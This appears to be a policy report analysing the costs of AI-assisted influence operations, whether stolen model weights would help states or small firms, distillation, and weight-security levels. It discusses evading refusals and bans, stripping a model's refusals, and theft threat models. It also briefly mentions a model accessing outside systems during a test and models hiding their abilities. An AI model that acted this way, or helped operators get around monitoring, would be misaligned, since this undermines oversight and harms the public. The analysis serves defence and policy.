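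Better models could save more by making the reviewer unnecessary. At a cent per post with no review, the 10 million posts would cost $100,000 instead of $4.4 million. Some operators seem to have skipped review already, since CopyCop published articles that still contained the model's instructions, which anyone checking them would have noticed. But no model can save more on writing than the $4.4 million the operation was spending on it.

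### What refusals and bans cost

If each draft from a hosted model has a probability λ of leading to a ban, and each ban costs P to get around, then the cost of a post becomes:

cost per AI post = (w ÷ αL + IC + Pλ) ÷ p

Musser assumed that getting around a ban takes between half an hour and two hours of someone's time, which costs $6.84 on average. A 1 per cent chance of a ban per draft would then add about 9 cents to the cost of each usable post, raising it from 13 cents to 22, half the cost of a human-written post. If human writers were the only alternative, the company would have to catch about 4 per cent of drafts to make the operators give up on AI. If it caught fewer than 0.1 per cent, monitoring would add almost nothing to their costs.

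Refusals lower p, the share of requests that produce a usable draft. If a hosted model that would otherwise produce usable drafts for 75 per cent of requests refuses half of them, only 37.5 per cent produce one, and the cost per post doubles to 26 cents. The actual increase is somewhat smaller, because a refusal takes less time to read than a draft.

An open-weight model makes both measures much less effective. Suppose 70 per cent of its drafts are usable, compared with 75 per cent of the hosted model's. Ten million posts would cost about $1.41 million with the open-weight model and $1.31 million with the hosted one. Monitoring can add at most the difference, about $94,000, to the operators' costs, because they would switch models if it added more. Without an open-weight model, it could add up to the full $3.1 million.

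Musser's sensitivity analysis gives a much higher maximum for this comparison, $740,000. That figure is hard to reconcile with the formula, or with the paper's maximum of under $250,000 for an open-weight model that is further behind. The smaller number is probably right.

The assumed penalty is also too low for 2026. A ban can now come with a public report that exposes the whole campaign, which sets an operation back by far more than two hours' work. A harsher penalty gives operators a stronger reason to switch to an open-weight model, but it doesn't change the maximum cost, because the cost of switching stays the same.

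Switching from a hosted model to an operator's own has fixed costs. Musser estimated that spending $600 to adapt an open-weight model would pay for itself after about 130,000 posts, if the hosted model were equally good and its provider caught one draft in a thousand. Training a new model for $4.6 million, an estimate of what GPT-3 cost, would pay for itself only after about 410 million posts. Many operators will accept higher costs to avoid learning a new tool.

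### Where the money goes

Musser's formulas cover only the cost of writing content, and Musser notes that maintaining a large set of fake accounts often costs more.

The Internet Research Agency is the best-documented older case. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) concerns the chief accountant of Project Lakhta, the wider Russian programme that included the agency. The project spent about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017, only part of it on campaigns in the United States. In the first half of 2018 it budgeted over $10 million, including about $66,000 for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and $18,000 for bloggers and Twitter accounts, together less than 1 per cent of the total.

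The complaint doesn't give a figure for writers' pay. A 2014 BuzzFeed News article that Musser cites put the agency's budget that year at $10 million, with half set aside for cash payments, probably wages for its 600 staff. Some were designers, analysts or technicians. If we assume half the staff were writers, writing took a quarter of the budget, and cutting its cost by two-thirds would have saved about 17 per cent, or $2 million of the 2016 total.

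A leak from Politology, the Russian network connected to the Central African radio campaign, shows how a more recent operation spends its money. Politology spent about $750,000 a month between January and October 2024, according to All Eyes on Wagner's *A New Chef in the Kitchen* (2026). The table compares some of its costs with that average. These costs come from different months and may overlap, so the shares are approximate.

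| Cost | Amount | Share of an average month |
|---|---|---|
| Placing 516 articles, posts and videos (August 2024) | $340,000 | 45% |
| Budget that partly funded the Central African radio station (May 2024) | Nearly $100,000 | 13% |
| Writing 516 items at $50 each (estimate) | $26,000 | 3% |
| Rent for the St Petersburg office (January 2024) | $1,900 | 0.3% |

*Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) reports that a Central African journalist earned $50 per article for the same network. At that rate, even if a model had written all 516 items for free, Politology would have saved only about 3 per cent of its monthly spending. Publication cost far more, with the network paying up to $600 for an article in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for one on Libya. Forbidden Stories reports that the network claimed to have placed about 250 articles in Argentina for around $280,000, or about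 $1,100 each. These payments did not always make the articles look like independent journalism. The website Pulse Live Kenya told the investigators that it had labelled the network's articles as paid content.

Most of the remaining money went on people and their work on the ground. By May 2024 the network had 98 operatives. All Eyes on Wagner's *Anatomy of Deception* (2026) describes telephone polls of over a thousand people, payments to sources in government ministries, graffiti artists and paid demonstrations. The head of the media department ordered Facebook accounts from a supplier on Telegram, specifying the names and sexes of their supposed owners. Operatives also risked arrest. Chad arrested two in September 2024 and held them for about two months, and Angola arrested two more in August 2025.

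Politology has a translation desk, and 34 of its staff monitored events in 15 countries. A model could take over some of this work. Language models are good at reading and summarising news, so an operation might save more by using them for analysis than for writing propaganda.

There are no comparable accounts for a Chinese contractor, but GoLaxy's documents show what it found expensive. To avoid detection, it has each persona post from its own device, with a stable internet address and in a consistent time zone. Ohlberg points out that this makes the personas harder to catch but also harder to run in large numbers. GoLaxy's models could already write in any language it needed, but the company struggled to create Facebook personas and was short of funds.

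Russia's Social Design Agency had also made comments very cheap to produce. VSquare found that the agency employed eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator". If its claim of 33.9 million comments in four months is even roughly true, software must have posted nearly all of them, and a language model would have saved little labour. The agency found it harder to attract readers. Its Armenian outlet, Yerevan First, supposedly had 2.5 million users a month, but in May 2026 The Insider found that the outlet had 81 followers on the Russian network VK and six on Facebook.

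Operators who can afford it sometimes pay to reach an audience that someone else has built. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted*, the Russian broadcaster RT covertly channelled nearly $10 million to American online commentators. The same money would pay human writers for about 23 million posts at 44 cents each. Kohanets, in *Russia Boosts Foreign Propaganda Budget by 54% to Record $1.85 Billion*, reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia allocated $1.85 billion to foreign propaganda in 2026. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the total probably includes overt media. If the estimate is roughly right, a $3 million saving on writing is under 0.2 per cent of the budget.

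The best counterexample is Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles and used ChatGPT to write pitches to editors. Placing 100 articles at Politology's average price of about $660 would have cost about $66,000. If good pitches got the articles published for free, the model reduced the cost of distribution as well as writing.

### The cost of persuading one person

Chen and colleagues estimated what an openly run campaign would pay to change one American's mind with video advertisements or a chatbot. They measured support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. In their first experiment, the video and the chatbot each raised support by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later.

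People in an experiment have to watch the video, whereas most people ignore advertisements. The researchers therefore asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive in real life. The median answer was 14 per cent, but they used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, because field studies often find very small effects. Campaigners told them that a thousand showings cost about $50:

cost per person persuaded by advertisement = ($50 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

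For the chatbot, they measured what it cost to get people to talk to it. Advertisements on Meta's platforms for $199.74 produced 55 conversations, or $3.68 each with the cost of running the model included:

cost per person persuaded by chatbot = $3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74

Offering people a dollar to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys, reduced it to $48.

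The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues discounted the advertisement's effect by 99 per cent and didn't discount the chatbot's at all. With the experts' median answer, persuading someone with an advertisement would cost about $7, roughly a seventh of the chatbot's lowest cost. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may favour the chatbot, and that people recruited through Prolific were more willing to engage with it than people on Meta's platforms.

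The chatbot would also run out of people to talk to. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would change 5,500 minds. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would change about 57,000, if strangers kept responding at the same rate. A covert operation would also have to hide who was paying, which would add to its costs.

Running the model accounted for 5 cents of the $3.68, so a free model would reduce the cost per person persuaded from $74 to $73. A more persuasive model would reduce it much more. Claude Sonnet 5 may be about 45 per cent more persuasive than the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, and an improvement of that size would reduce the cost to $51.

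### Two operators, three tools

The following example puts these costs into the decomposition for two operators: a large state agency that pays outlets to publish articles, as Politology does, and a small influence-for-hire firm that posts comments from fake accounts. Each operator's monthly budget stays the same whatever tools it has, and it uses any money it saves on writing to publish more.

| Input | State agency | Small firm |
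|---|---|---|
| Monthly budget for writing and distribution | $340,000 (Politology, August 2024) | $5,000 (assumed) |
| Distribution cost per item | $610 (Politology's $660 average minus $50 for writing) | $0.06 (assumed) |
| Writing cost per item, no AI | $50 (the Central African journalist's pay) | $0.44 (Musser's average) |
| Writing cost, open-weight model | $16 (assumes 70% of drafts are usable) | $0.14 (same assumption) |
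| Writing cost, frontier model | $12.50 (assumes 90% are usable) | $0.11 (same assumption) |
| Real readers per item | 2,000 (assumed) | 5 (assumed) |
| Persuasion effect per reader | 1 percentage point (assumed) | 0.1 points (assumed) |
| Frontier model's persuasion effect, relative to the other tools | 1.1 (assumed) | 1.1 (assumed) |
| Share of the effect left after a month | 0.4 (assumed; close to GPT-4o's result) | 0.4 (assumed) |

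The article prices are based on the assumption that AI cuts the cost of an article by the same proportion as it cuts the cost of a post. The one-point effect is a compromise between estimates that range from 0.2 to 3 points. Those estimates come from applying the experts' discounts to the result of the 2021 survey experiment, in which propaganda articles raised agreement by 23 points.

Without AI, the agency can afford 515 articles a month:

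515 × 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 4,120 people persuaded

With an open-weight model, the operation can publish 543 articles and persuade 4,344 people. With a frontier model, it can publish 546 and persuade 4,805. An open-weight model increases the firm's output from 10,000 posts to 25,000 and the number of people it persuades from 20 to 50. A frontier model increases these to about 29,400 posts and 65 people. If the firm has to spend $600 adapting the open-weight model, it publishes 3,000 fewer posts in the first month.

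The open-weight model therefore raises the firm's effect by 150 per cent, or 30 people, and the agency's by 5 per cent, or 224 people. The firm's percentage gain is larger because writing makes up most of its costs but only a small part of the agency's. The agency gains more people because it already had far more readers.

The uplift depends most on whether readers per item hold steady as output grows and on how much more persuasive the frontier model is. The table shows how many people the operation persuades each month as these two assumptions change.

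| Readers | Frontier model's relative persuasion effect | Agency, open-weight | Agency, frontier | Firm, open-weight | Firm, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number per item | 1.0 | 4,344 | 4,368 | 50 | 59 |
| Same number per item | 1.1 | 4,344 | 4,805 | 50 | 65 |
| Same number per item | 1.45 | 4,344 | 6,334 | 50 | 85 |
| Same total, however many items | 1.0 | 4,120 | 4,120 | 20 | 20 |
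| Same total, however many items | 1.1 | 4,120 | 4,532 | 20 | 22 |
| Same total, however many items | 1.45 | 4,120 | 5,974 | 20 | 29 |

If the total number of readers is fixed, cheaper writing doesn't help either operator. The firm loses its gain from the open-weight model if its readers per post fall from five to two, and the agency loses its gain if readers per article fall from 2,000 to about 1,900. If posting more also gets accounts banned, as may have happened to Operation Overload, the firm could persuade fewer people than it did without AI.

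For the agency, almost all of the frontier model's advantage over the open-weight one comes from the persuasion assumption. If the two models were equally persuasive, the frontier model would add 24 people a month. The 1.45 figure comes from live conversations, and there is little reason to expect such a large difference between articles written by the two models, so the lower rows for persuasion are more realistic for this kind of campaign. An operation built on conversations could be closer to 1.45, but it would first have to find people willing to talk.

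The example also uses AI only to write posts. If the firm could trust a frontier model to post without review, writing would cost about a cent per post and the same $5,000 would pay for 71,000 posts. With five readers per post and no persuasion advantage, those posts would persuade 143 people, more than in any other case for the firm.

The agency would gain more from using AI in the office. Besides the $340,000 in the example, Politology spent about $410,000 in an average month on analysts, managers, travel, events and other costs. Assuming a model could cut these other costs by a tenth, the agency could buy another 66 articles a month, about twice as many as it gained from cheaper writing.

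## Who would gain from stolen weights: strong states or weaker actors

Both operators in that example could use a frontier model by opening an account with its maker. Stealing the weights would help them only if it gave them something an account doesn't.

### What a thief would get

Besides escaping refusals, bans and monitoring, a thief might get a model that the general public can't use, such as Claude Mythos 5. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee thinks an unreleased model would be well worth stealing if it sped up the thief's own AI research, but is less sure it would be if it didn't.

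Removing a stolen model's refusals takes some work. CopyCop could download versions of Llama 3 that other people had already altered, but a thief would have to retrain a much larger model alone.

Stealing a model's weights would not give the thief followers, radio stations or friendly editors. The model's training data may cover Bolivian politics in detail, but not which journalist in La Paz would take money for a story. The thief would also be left with the version it stole, while the developer's customers get a new one every few months.

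Running the model takes computing power and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study for the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues thought a thief might work out the architecture from the weights. They put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). At that rate, generating ten million 75-word posts would cost less than $5,000.

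It is harder to get a machine large enough to run the model at all. Developers of closed models rarely publish their size, but Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* If a thief compresses a model of that size to half a byte per parameter, it takes up:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

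Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill ten of them. Running the model takes additional memory, so the thief would want two servers with eight chips each, and engineers who can split a model across both servers. Retraining the model would take more. Most states could get sixteen chips, even under sanctions. A small firm would probably have to rent them, which means putting the stolen model on someone else's computers.

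### How long the lead would last

Whoever steals a model's weights loses their lead once anyone can download an equally good model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

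Other comparisons give longer lags. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at hacking and computer security skills. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests may be more reliable, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

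In influence operations, closed models' lead over open ones matters mainly for running whole campaigns, which is more like hacking or a long software job, where the model has to get past one obstacle after another. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind in the length of job they can do. At that lag, when a closed model can handle jobs that take a person 12 hours, an open one can handle jobs that take about seven.

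For a single theft, the arithmetic is roughly:

useful lead = open-weight lag − months since the model's release − months to set it up

If a state steals a model a month after its release and needs another month to retrain and install it, it gets two months of use before a free model catches up with a four-month lag, or five months with a seven-month lag. If it steals the model two months before release, it gets five or eight months.

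That is long enough for an election campaign, but not for the years it takes to build a trusted front organisation. If the thief stays inside the developer's network and takes each new model as it appears, the lead lasts until someone notices the intrusion.

These lags also compare open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use, so someone who stole an unreleased model could be further ahead. But Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches the general score that Claude Fable 5.1 reached in early September, the month Mythos 5.1 got almost full marks on Anthropic's influence test. A free model may therefore already be good at running campaigns, although general ability doesn't reliably predict results on that test.

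### Copying a model without stealing it

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

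The numbers have since grown. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot. Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. They used the transcripts to help train the company's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to another. Anthropic competes with these companies and made the attributions itself, but OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns against their models.

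Distillation has proved easier than RAND's experts expected. In 2024 they gave even the most capable states only about an even chance of making useful progress with it, though they warned that the estimate could change quickly.

Distillation reduces the incentive to steal weights. A Chinese company can train its own model on a frontier model's outputs and get some of what the weights would give it, at the risk of losing some accounts. Several of these companies publish their models' weights, so an influence-for-hire firm in Istanbul or Paris can download the distilled model without the original developer's safeguards. A state that stole the weights would have good reason to keep them to itself, so distillation probably helps weak actors more than theft would.

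Just Security cautions that outsiders can't easily measure how much any one distillation campaign improved the copier's model. Distillation also works only on models the copier can query. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, so theft may be the only way for a rival to copy a model of that kind.

Safeguards can also make a model's skills harder to copy. The Chinese company Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills because Anthropic's protections spoiled the results, and turned to models with weaker protections. Similar protections seem unlikely to stop the copying of skills used in influence operations, such as arguing, translating and writing in character, because AI companies sell those skills to ordinary customers.

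### Who could carry out a theft

Nevo and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. They asked experts how likely each class was to succeed with each of 38 attack methods. The table shows three of these methods.

| Class | Resources | Finding and using an unknown software flaw | Bribing an insider | Getting a recruit hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
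| OC2: professional opportunist | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | 20–40% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with access | 60–80% | 60–80% | Up to 20% |
| OC4: standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Over 80% | 60–80% | 40–60% |
| OC5: top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

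Each percentage is the chance of getting closer to the weights rather than of stealing them, which may take several such steps. The percentages are also for an ordinary technology company with basic security in 2024. AI developers have more to protect and have presumably taken stronger precautions. Still, Nevo and colleagues concluded that nobody could then secure an internet-connected model against an OC5 attack, and that the leading cyber powers could each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

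An influence agency would rarely find a lead of a few months worth the cost of stealing weights. Politology, the Russian network that spent $750,000 a month, would need more than a year's budget to pay for a $10 million OC4 attack. The same money would buy about 15,000 articles at Politology's average price, or more than two years' output at its August 2024 rate.

A state that steals a frontier model would probably do so for military purposes or AI research. Its propagandists could then use the model for little more than the cost of running it. The effect on influence operations therefore depends on whether the state would share the model with them and how much they would gain from it.

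AI may also be making theft easier for small groups. Anthropic describes one person who, with Claude's help, broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations and took political donors' records. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. RAND's table may therefore underrate OC2 and OC3 attackers today. However, those targets were probably much easier to attack than an AI developer's weights, and an intruder who reached the weights would still have to copy a terabyte or more unnoticed.

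### Comparing the actors

The table applies these considerations to six kinds of actor. "Gain" means what stolen weights would add to an actor's influence operations beyond what its best alternative offers. The gains are rough judgements, and so are the classes, because RAND did not assign countries to them.

| Actor | Best alternative | Ability to steal | Ability to run the model | Likely gain |
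|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Its own companies' models, distillation | High (OC5) | High | Small and brief |
| Russia | Chinese and American open-weight models, hosted accounts through VPNs | High (OC4–OC5) | Moderate | Small to moderate |
| Iran | Hosted accounts through VPNs, open-weight models | Moderate (OC3–OC4) | Limited, but enough for propaganda | Moderate if it succeeded |
| Smaller states | Hosted accounts, hired firms, open-weight models | Mostly low (OC2–OC3) | Varies widely | Moderate, but seldom within reach |
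| Influence-for-hire firms | Hosted accounts, open-weight models | Low (OC2) | Low without rented servers | Large as a percentage, small in people reached |
| Lone operators | Hosted accounts, small models on a home computer | Very low (OC1–OC2) | Almost none | Little they could use |

China has the least to gain from stolen weights. Its companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and its police already run some of them on their own machines. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14 per cent. China's smaller share limits its ability to train new models, but an influence campaign needs only a tiny fraction of the capacity it has.

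The weakest actors could gain the most relative to what they achieve now. In the cost example, a frontier model improved the small firm's results by 18 to 70 per cent over an open-weight model, or nine to 35 more people a month, if readers per post held steady. Such a firm couldn't steal the weights, would struggle to run the model, and can rent almost the same capability for a few hundred dollars. A lone operator can wait, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match frontier models within a year.

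The actors best able to steal a frontier model tend to have the closest substitutes for it, while those who would gain most can seldom steal or run one. Russia fits this pattern least well, because it has excellent hackers and established propaganda outlets but no AI company close to the frontier. If any state could both steal a model and make real use of it in influence operations, it would probably be Russia. But Russian operators can download Kimi like anyone else, and John Mark Dougan's choice of small Llama models for CopyCop suggests that they haven't needed a model that writes better.

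### Resale, leaks and gifts

Weaker actors wouldn't need to steal a model themselves if the thief passed it on, most simply by selling it. Banerjee guesses that a state might pay over $100 million for a frontier model's weights, but doubts they are worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind. No influence firm could afford that. A criminal group might sell copies cheaply to many buyers, but each sale would lower the value of the next copy and raise the chance that someone posts the files online.

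People already sell stolen access to AI models, which is cheaper to use than stolen weights. Anthropic found that criminals who had broken into software companies took a customer's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks. Other people resell Claude accounts to users in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Using a stolen key requires no chips or engineers, and the victim pays the bill. But buyers take a risk. One seller of discounted "Claude" access secretly passed requests to a different model and stole customers' passwords.

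A public leak would help weak actors more than a sale would, because anyone could get the files. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked online, shortly after Meta began sharing them with researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model.

If someone leaked a frontier model today, other people would soon remove its refusals and some would offer it as a cheap online service. Influence firms could then use a model they could neither steal nor run themselves. This would be the biggest exception to the pattern, but it would last only until legal open-weight models caught up with the leaked one.

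States have reasons to avoid causing such a leak, because publishing the weights would end their lead and reveal the theft. Banerjee points out that a developer could train a secret passphrase into its model and use it to recognise a stolen copy. An activist who believes that all models should be free would care much less about being found out.

A weak actor seems most likely to benefit as a proxy, when a state gives it access to a stolen model. The state can run the model on its own servers and give a contractor an account, so the contractor doesn't need the hardware to run it and the weights stay with the state. Such an arrangement would not be new, since Russian military intelligence reportedly paid for Dougan's servers. The danger for the state is that contractors are careless. The Social Design Agency, Politology and GoLaxy have all leaked internal documents. An intelligence service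 that had spent millions on getting a model might hesitate to give such contractors access, particularly if their job was to write comments that an open-weight model could write just as well.

A Chinese company could also use stolen weights to train its own models, without the bans that interrupt distillation, and then publish the improved models. Everyone would then have access to open-weight models that lag less far behind the frontier. Influence firms would benefit without knowing about the theft, but the thief's own lead would shrink.

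### Secrecy and automation

One argument that theft matters more than this is that it would make operations harder to find. OpenAI uncovered the Takaichi campaign through one user's paperwork, and it exposed the whole International Burke Institute through a few accounts that were writing promotional posts. If these groups had run a stolen model on their own servers, OpenAI could not have read their prompts.

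This loss would matter most with operations that publish little or nothing, because an AI company may be the only outsider able to notice them. Social media companies can find large numbers of fake accounts, but they can't tell that a foreign government wrote a witness's speech to the UN Human Rights Council. When the exiled Iranian opposition network had Claude imitate a real activist, the conversations took place in private.

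Frontier models may also soon make a different kind of campaign possible. Mythos 5.1's near-perfect score suggests that a model can do most of the work of running fake accounts, at least on a simulated platform. A Chinese app studio has already shown that AI personas can hold real people's attention. It used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented characters on dating apps, and in two weeks in April 2026 they talked to at least 25,000 people, according to Anthropic. The characters produced about 2.4 million messages, or roughly 90 per person.

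A state could use the same method on soldiers, exiles or undecided voters. Doing this by hand would take more staff than any troll farm could afford. If a stolen model did it without refusals or outside monitoring, the campaign might go undetected until an election was over. The failed campaigns described in takedown reports would then be a poor guide to how well future ones would work.

Even a small effect could decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. In the cost example, under the middle assumption about persuasiveness, the large agency persuaded 461 more people a month with the frontier model than with the open-weight one. A state that tries to influence dozens of elections could change a result if just one of them were that close.

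Secrecy is the weakest reason to steal a model, because operators can already get it by running an open-weight model on a private server, which leaves no more trace with an AI company than a stolen one does. Chinese police teams reportedly work this way, and so does CopyCop. For an operator who insists on secrecy, theft therefore adds only whatever ability the stolen model has beyond the open-weight one. The operators OpenAI caught had not taken this option, and a stolen model would have been harder for them to set up than a downloaded one.

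Stolen weights do spare an operator from choosing between secrecy and the best model. Even the hosted services of Chinese companies may be less private than their users think. Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude. Those requests included data from a Russian agency linked to the Ministry of Defence, and surveillance footage from a user probably connected to the Chinese army. An operator who wants privacy has to run the model locally, and several good models can be run that way.

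Investigators and platforms can also detect a campaign without seeing its prompts. CopyCop runs its own models, but Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* still exposed its network. The French advertising agency LKM gave itself away in September 2025 when its supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. By the ChatGPT user's own admission, platforms removed many of the Takaichi campaign's accounts, and they did so without seeing the prompts. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* reviewed seven well-known operations, including CopyCop and Spamouflage, and found that AI had made them faster and larger but that their content was still poor.

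A better model would improve the content and could avoid some timing mistakes, but the accounts used would still leave traces.

The dating apps are evidence of what AI personas can do, but the studio ran them on hosted access that it got through resellers. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the conversations that Anthropic sampled. Stolen weights would have spared the studio the eventual ban, but it didn't need them to start. The apps' users had signed up to meet someone, and when they became suspicious, the studio paid real people to appear on video calls. A political persona would have to find its own audience and might also need human helpers.

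A few hundred votes can decide a close election, but the 461 extra people come from an invented example. To affect the result, they would also have to be voters in the right state who changed their vote, not just their opinion on some issue. In the same example, the open-weight model already persuades 4,344 people a month. If an operation of that size can swing such a close election, it can usually do so with a free model.

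These replies are much less convincing for private operations against a few important people. A persona that talks only to a minister's adviser or a group of exiles may leave nothing for platforms or journalists to find. Small differences in ability could also matter more in these operations, because one clumsy message can end the relationship. An intelligence service can assign a trained officer to one target, but not to each of thousands. A state would gain the most from theft if it wanted thousands of such conversations and kept its access to a developer's newest models.

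## What this means for security priorities

Developers can try to keep their newest models away from such a state, but the cost rises steeply with the attacker's skill. They also can't spend that money on finding fake accounts or warning the people an operation is targeting.

### What each security level involves

Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, to match their five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND describes the costs in words, not dollars, so the last column is only a rough ranking.

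| Level | Meant to stop | Examples of added measures | Cost in money and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular updates, commercial security products | Low: mostly existing products and stricter settings |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security tests | Moderate: ordinary good practice, but applied everywhere |
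| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few people with access to weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence | Substantial: staff can use the weights only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers | High: clearly slower work, and perhaps redesigned data centres |
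| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers | Very high: years of research and building, probably with government help |

A limit on the rate of outgoing data would give a security team more time to notice the theft of a model. A compressed copy of a very large model takes up about 1.4 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about four hours over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second, but would need 16 days if the hardware allowed only one megabyte a second. Some of RAND's experts thought developers could impose such limits without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought they would be both ineffective and very disruptive.

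The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company has to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues thought that developers could take most of the urgent security steps within about a year, but that defences against the most capable states might take five years. New buildings and special hardware take longest, so a developer that waits until a model proves dangerous will be too late to protect it from those states.

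### Would influence operations justify a high level?

One way to approach this is to compare the cost of better security with the harm it would prevent:

benefit = reduction in the chance of theft × extra harm from a theft

Suppose an upgrade costs $100 million and lowers the chance of theft by 50 percentage points (both figures are invented). In the earlier cost example, a large state agency persuaded 461 more people a month with a frontier model than with an open-weight one. If the stolen model stays ahead for five months, the upgrade prevents:

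0.5 × 461 × 5 ≈ 1,150 changes of mind

Preventing one change of mind would cost about $87,000, whereas Chen and colleagues estimated that an openly run campaign can change someone's mind for $48 to $100. If the thief shared the model with twenty such agencies, the cost would still be over $4,000.

Other harms look very different in this calculation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If a theft added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200 billion disaster, such as an engineered epidemic, the same upgrade would pay for itself:

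0.5 × 0.001 × $200 billion = $100 million

Counting changed minds may understate the harm, because a state could also do damage on that scale by changing the result of a major election. For this to matter, the theft would have to add a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing such a result. That seems unlikely if the stolen model stays ahead of free models for only a few months, because persuading a few thousand more people across a country could change the result only in an extremely close race. It would be more plausible if the stolen model could do something that no free model could.

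Influence operations are a stronger reason to reach SL3 than to go beyond it. The weakest actors would benefit most from a public leak, and SL3 is designed to stop the disgruntled employees and criminal groups who might cause one. SL4 and SL5 are designed to stop leading cyber powers. Among these, China has very close substitutes for a stolen model, and Russia has usable ones.

### How current rules treat persuasion

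OpenAI tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability from December 2023 until April 2025. During that time, it said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) then removed persuasion from the framework. The company now relies on its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures would only briefly hold back someone who stole a model, because they depend on OpenAI training and running it.

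OpenAI gave no separate reason for the change in that announcement, but it published five criteria for the risks it tracks. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Most influence operations seem to fail the last three. They rarely do damage on the scale OpenAI has in mind, states ran them long before 2021, and many of the opinions they change later revert. But a model that held private conversations with tens of thousands of people at once would be new, and an election result is hard to reverse.

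According to Fortune, some safety experts praised the clearer risk categories in the April 2025 changes, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, voiced concern about the changes. One objection to the criteria is that a company that prepares only for harms it can already describe will be late in preparing for new ones. OpenAI partly answered this by creating "research categories" for threats it doesn't yet understand well, such as models that hide their abilities during tests, but it did not include persuasion. The company has since started another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test.

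Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to add severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory. For models that reach it, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It decided against more expensive security because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society has other defenses.

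The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the new security level but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. This matters particularly for manipulation because the framework gives no number for "substantially" and Google decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

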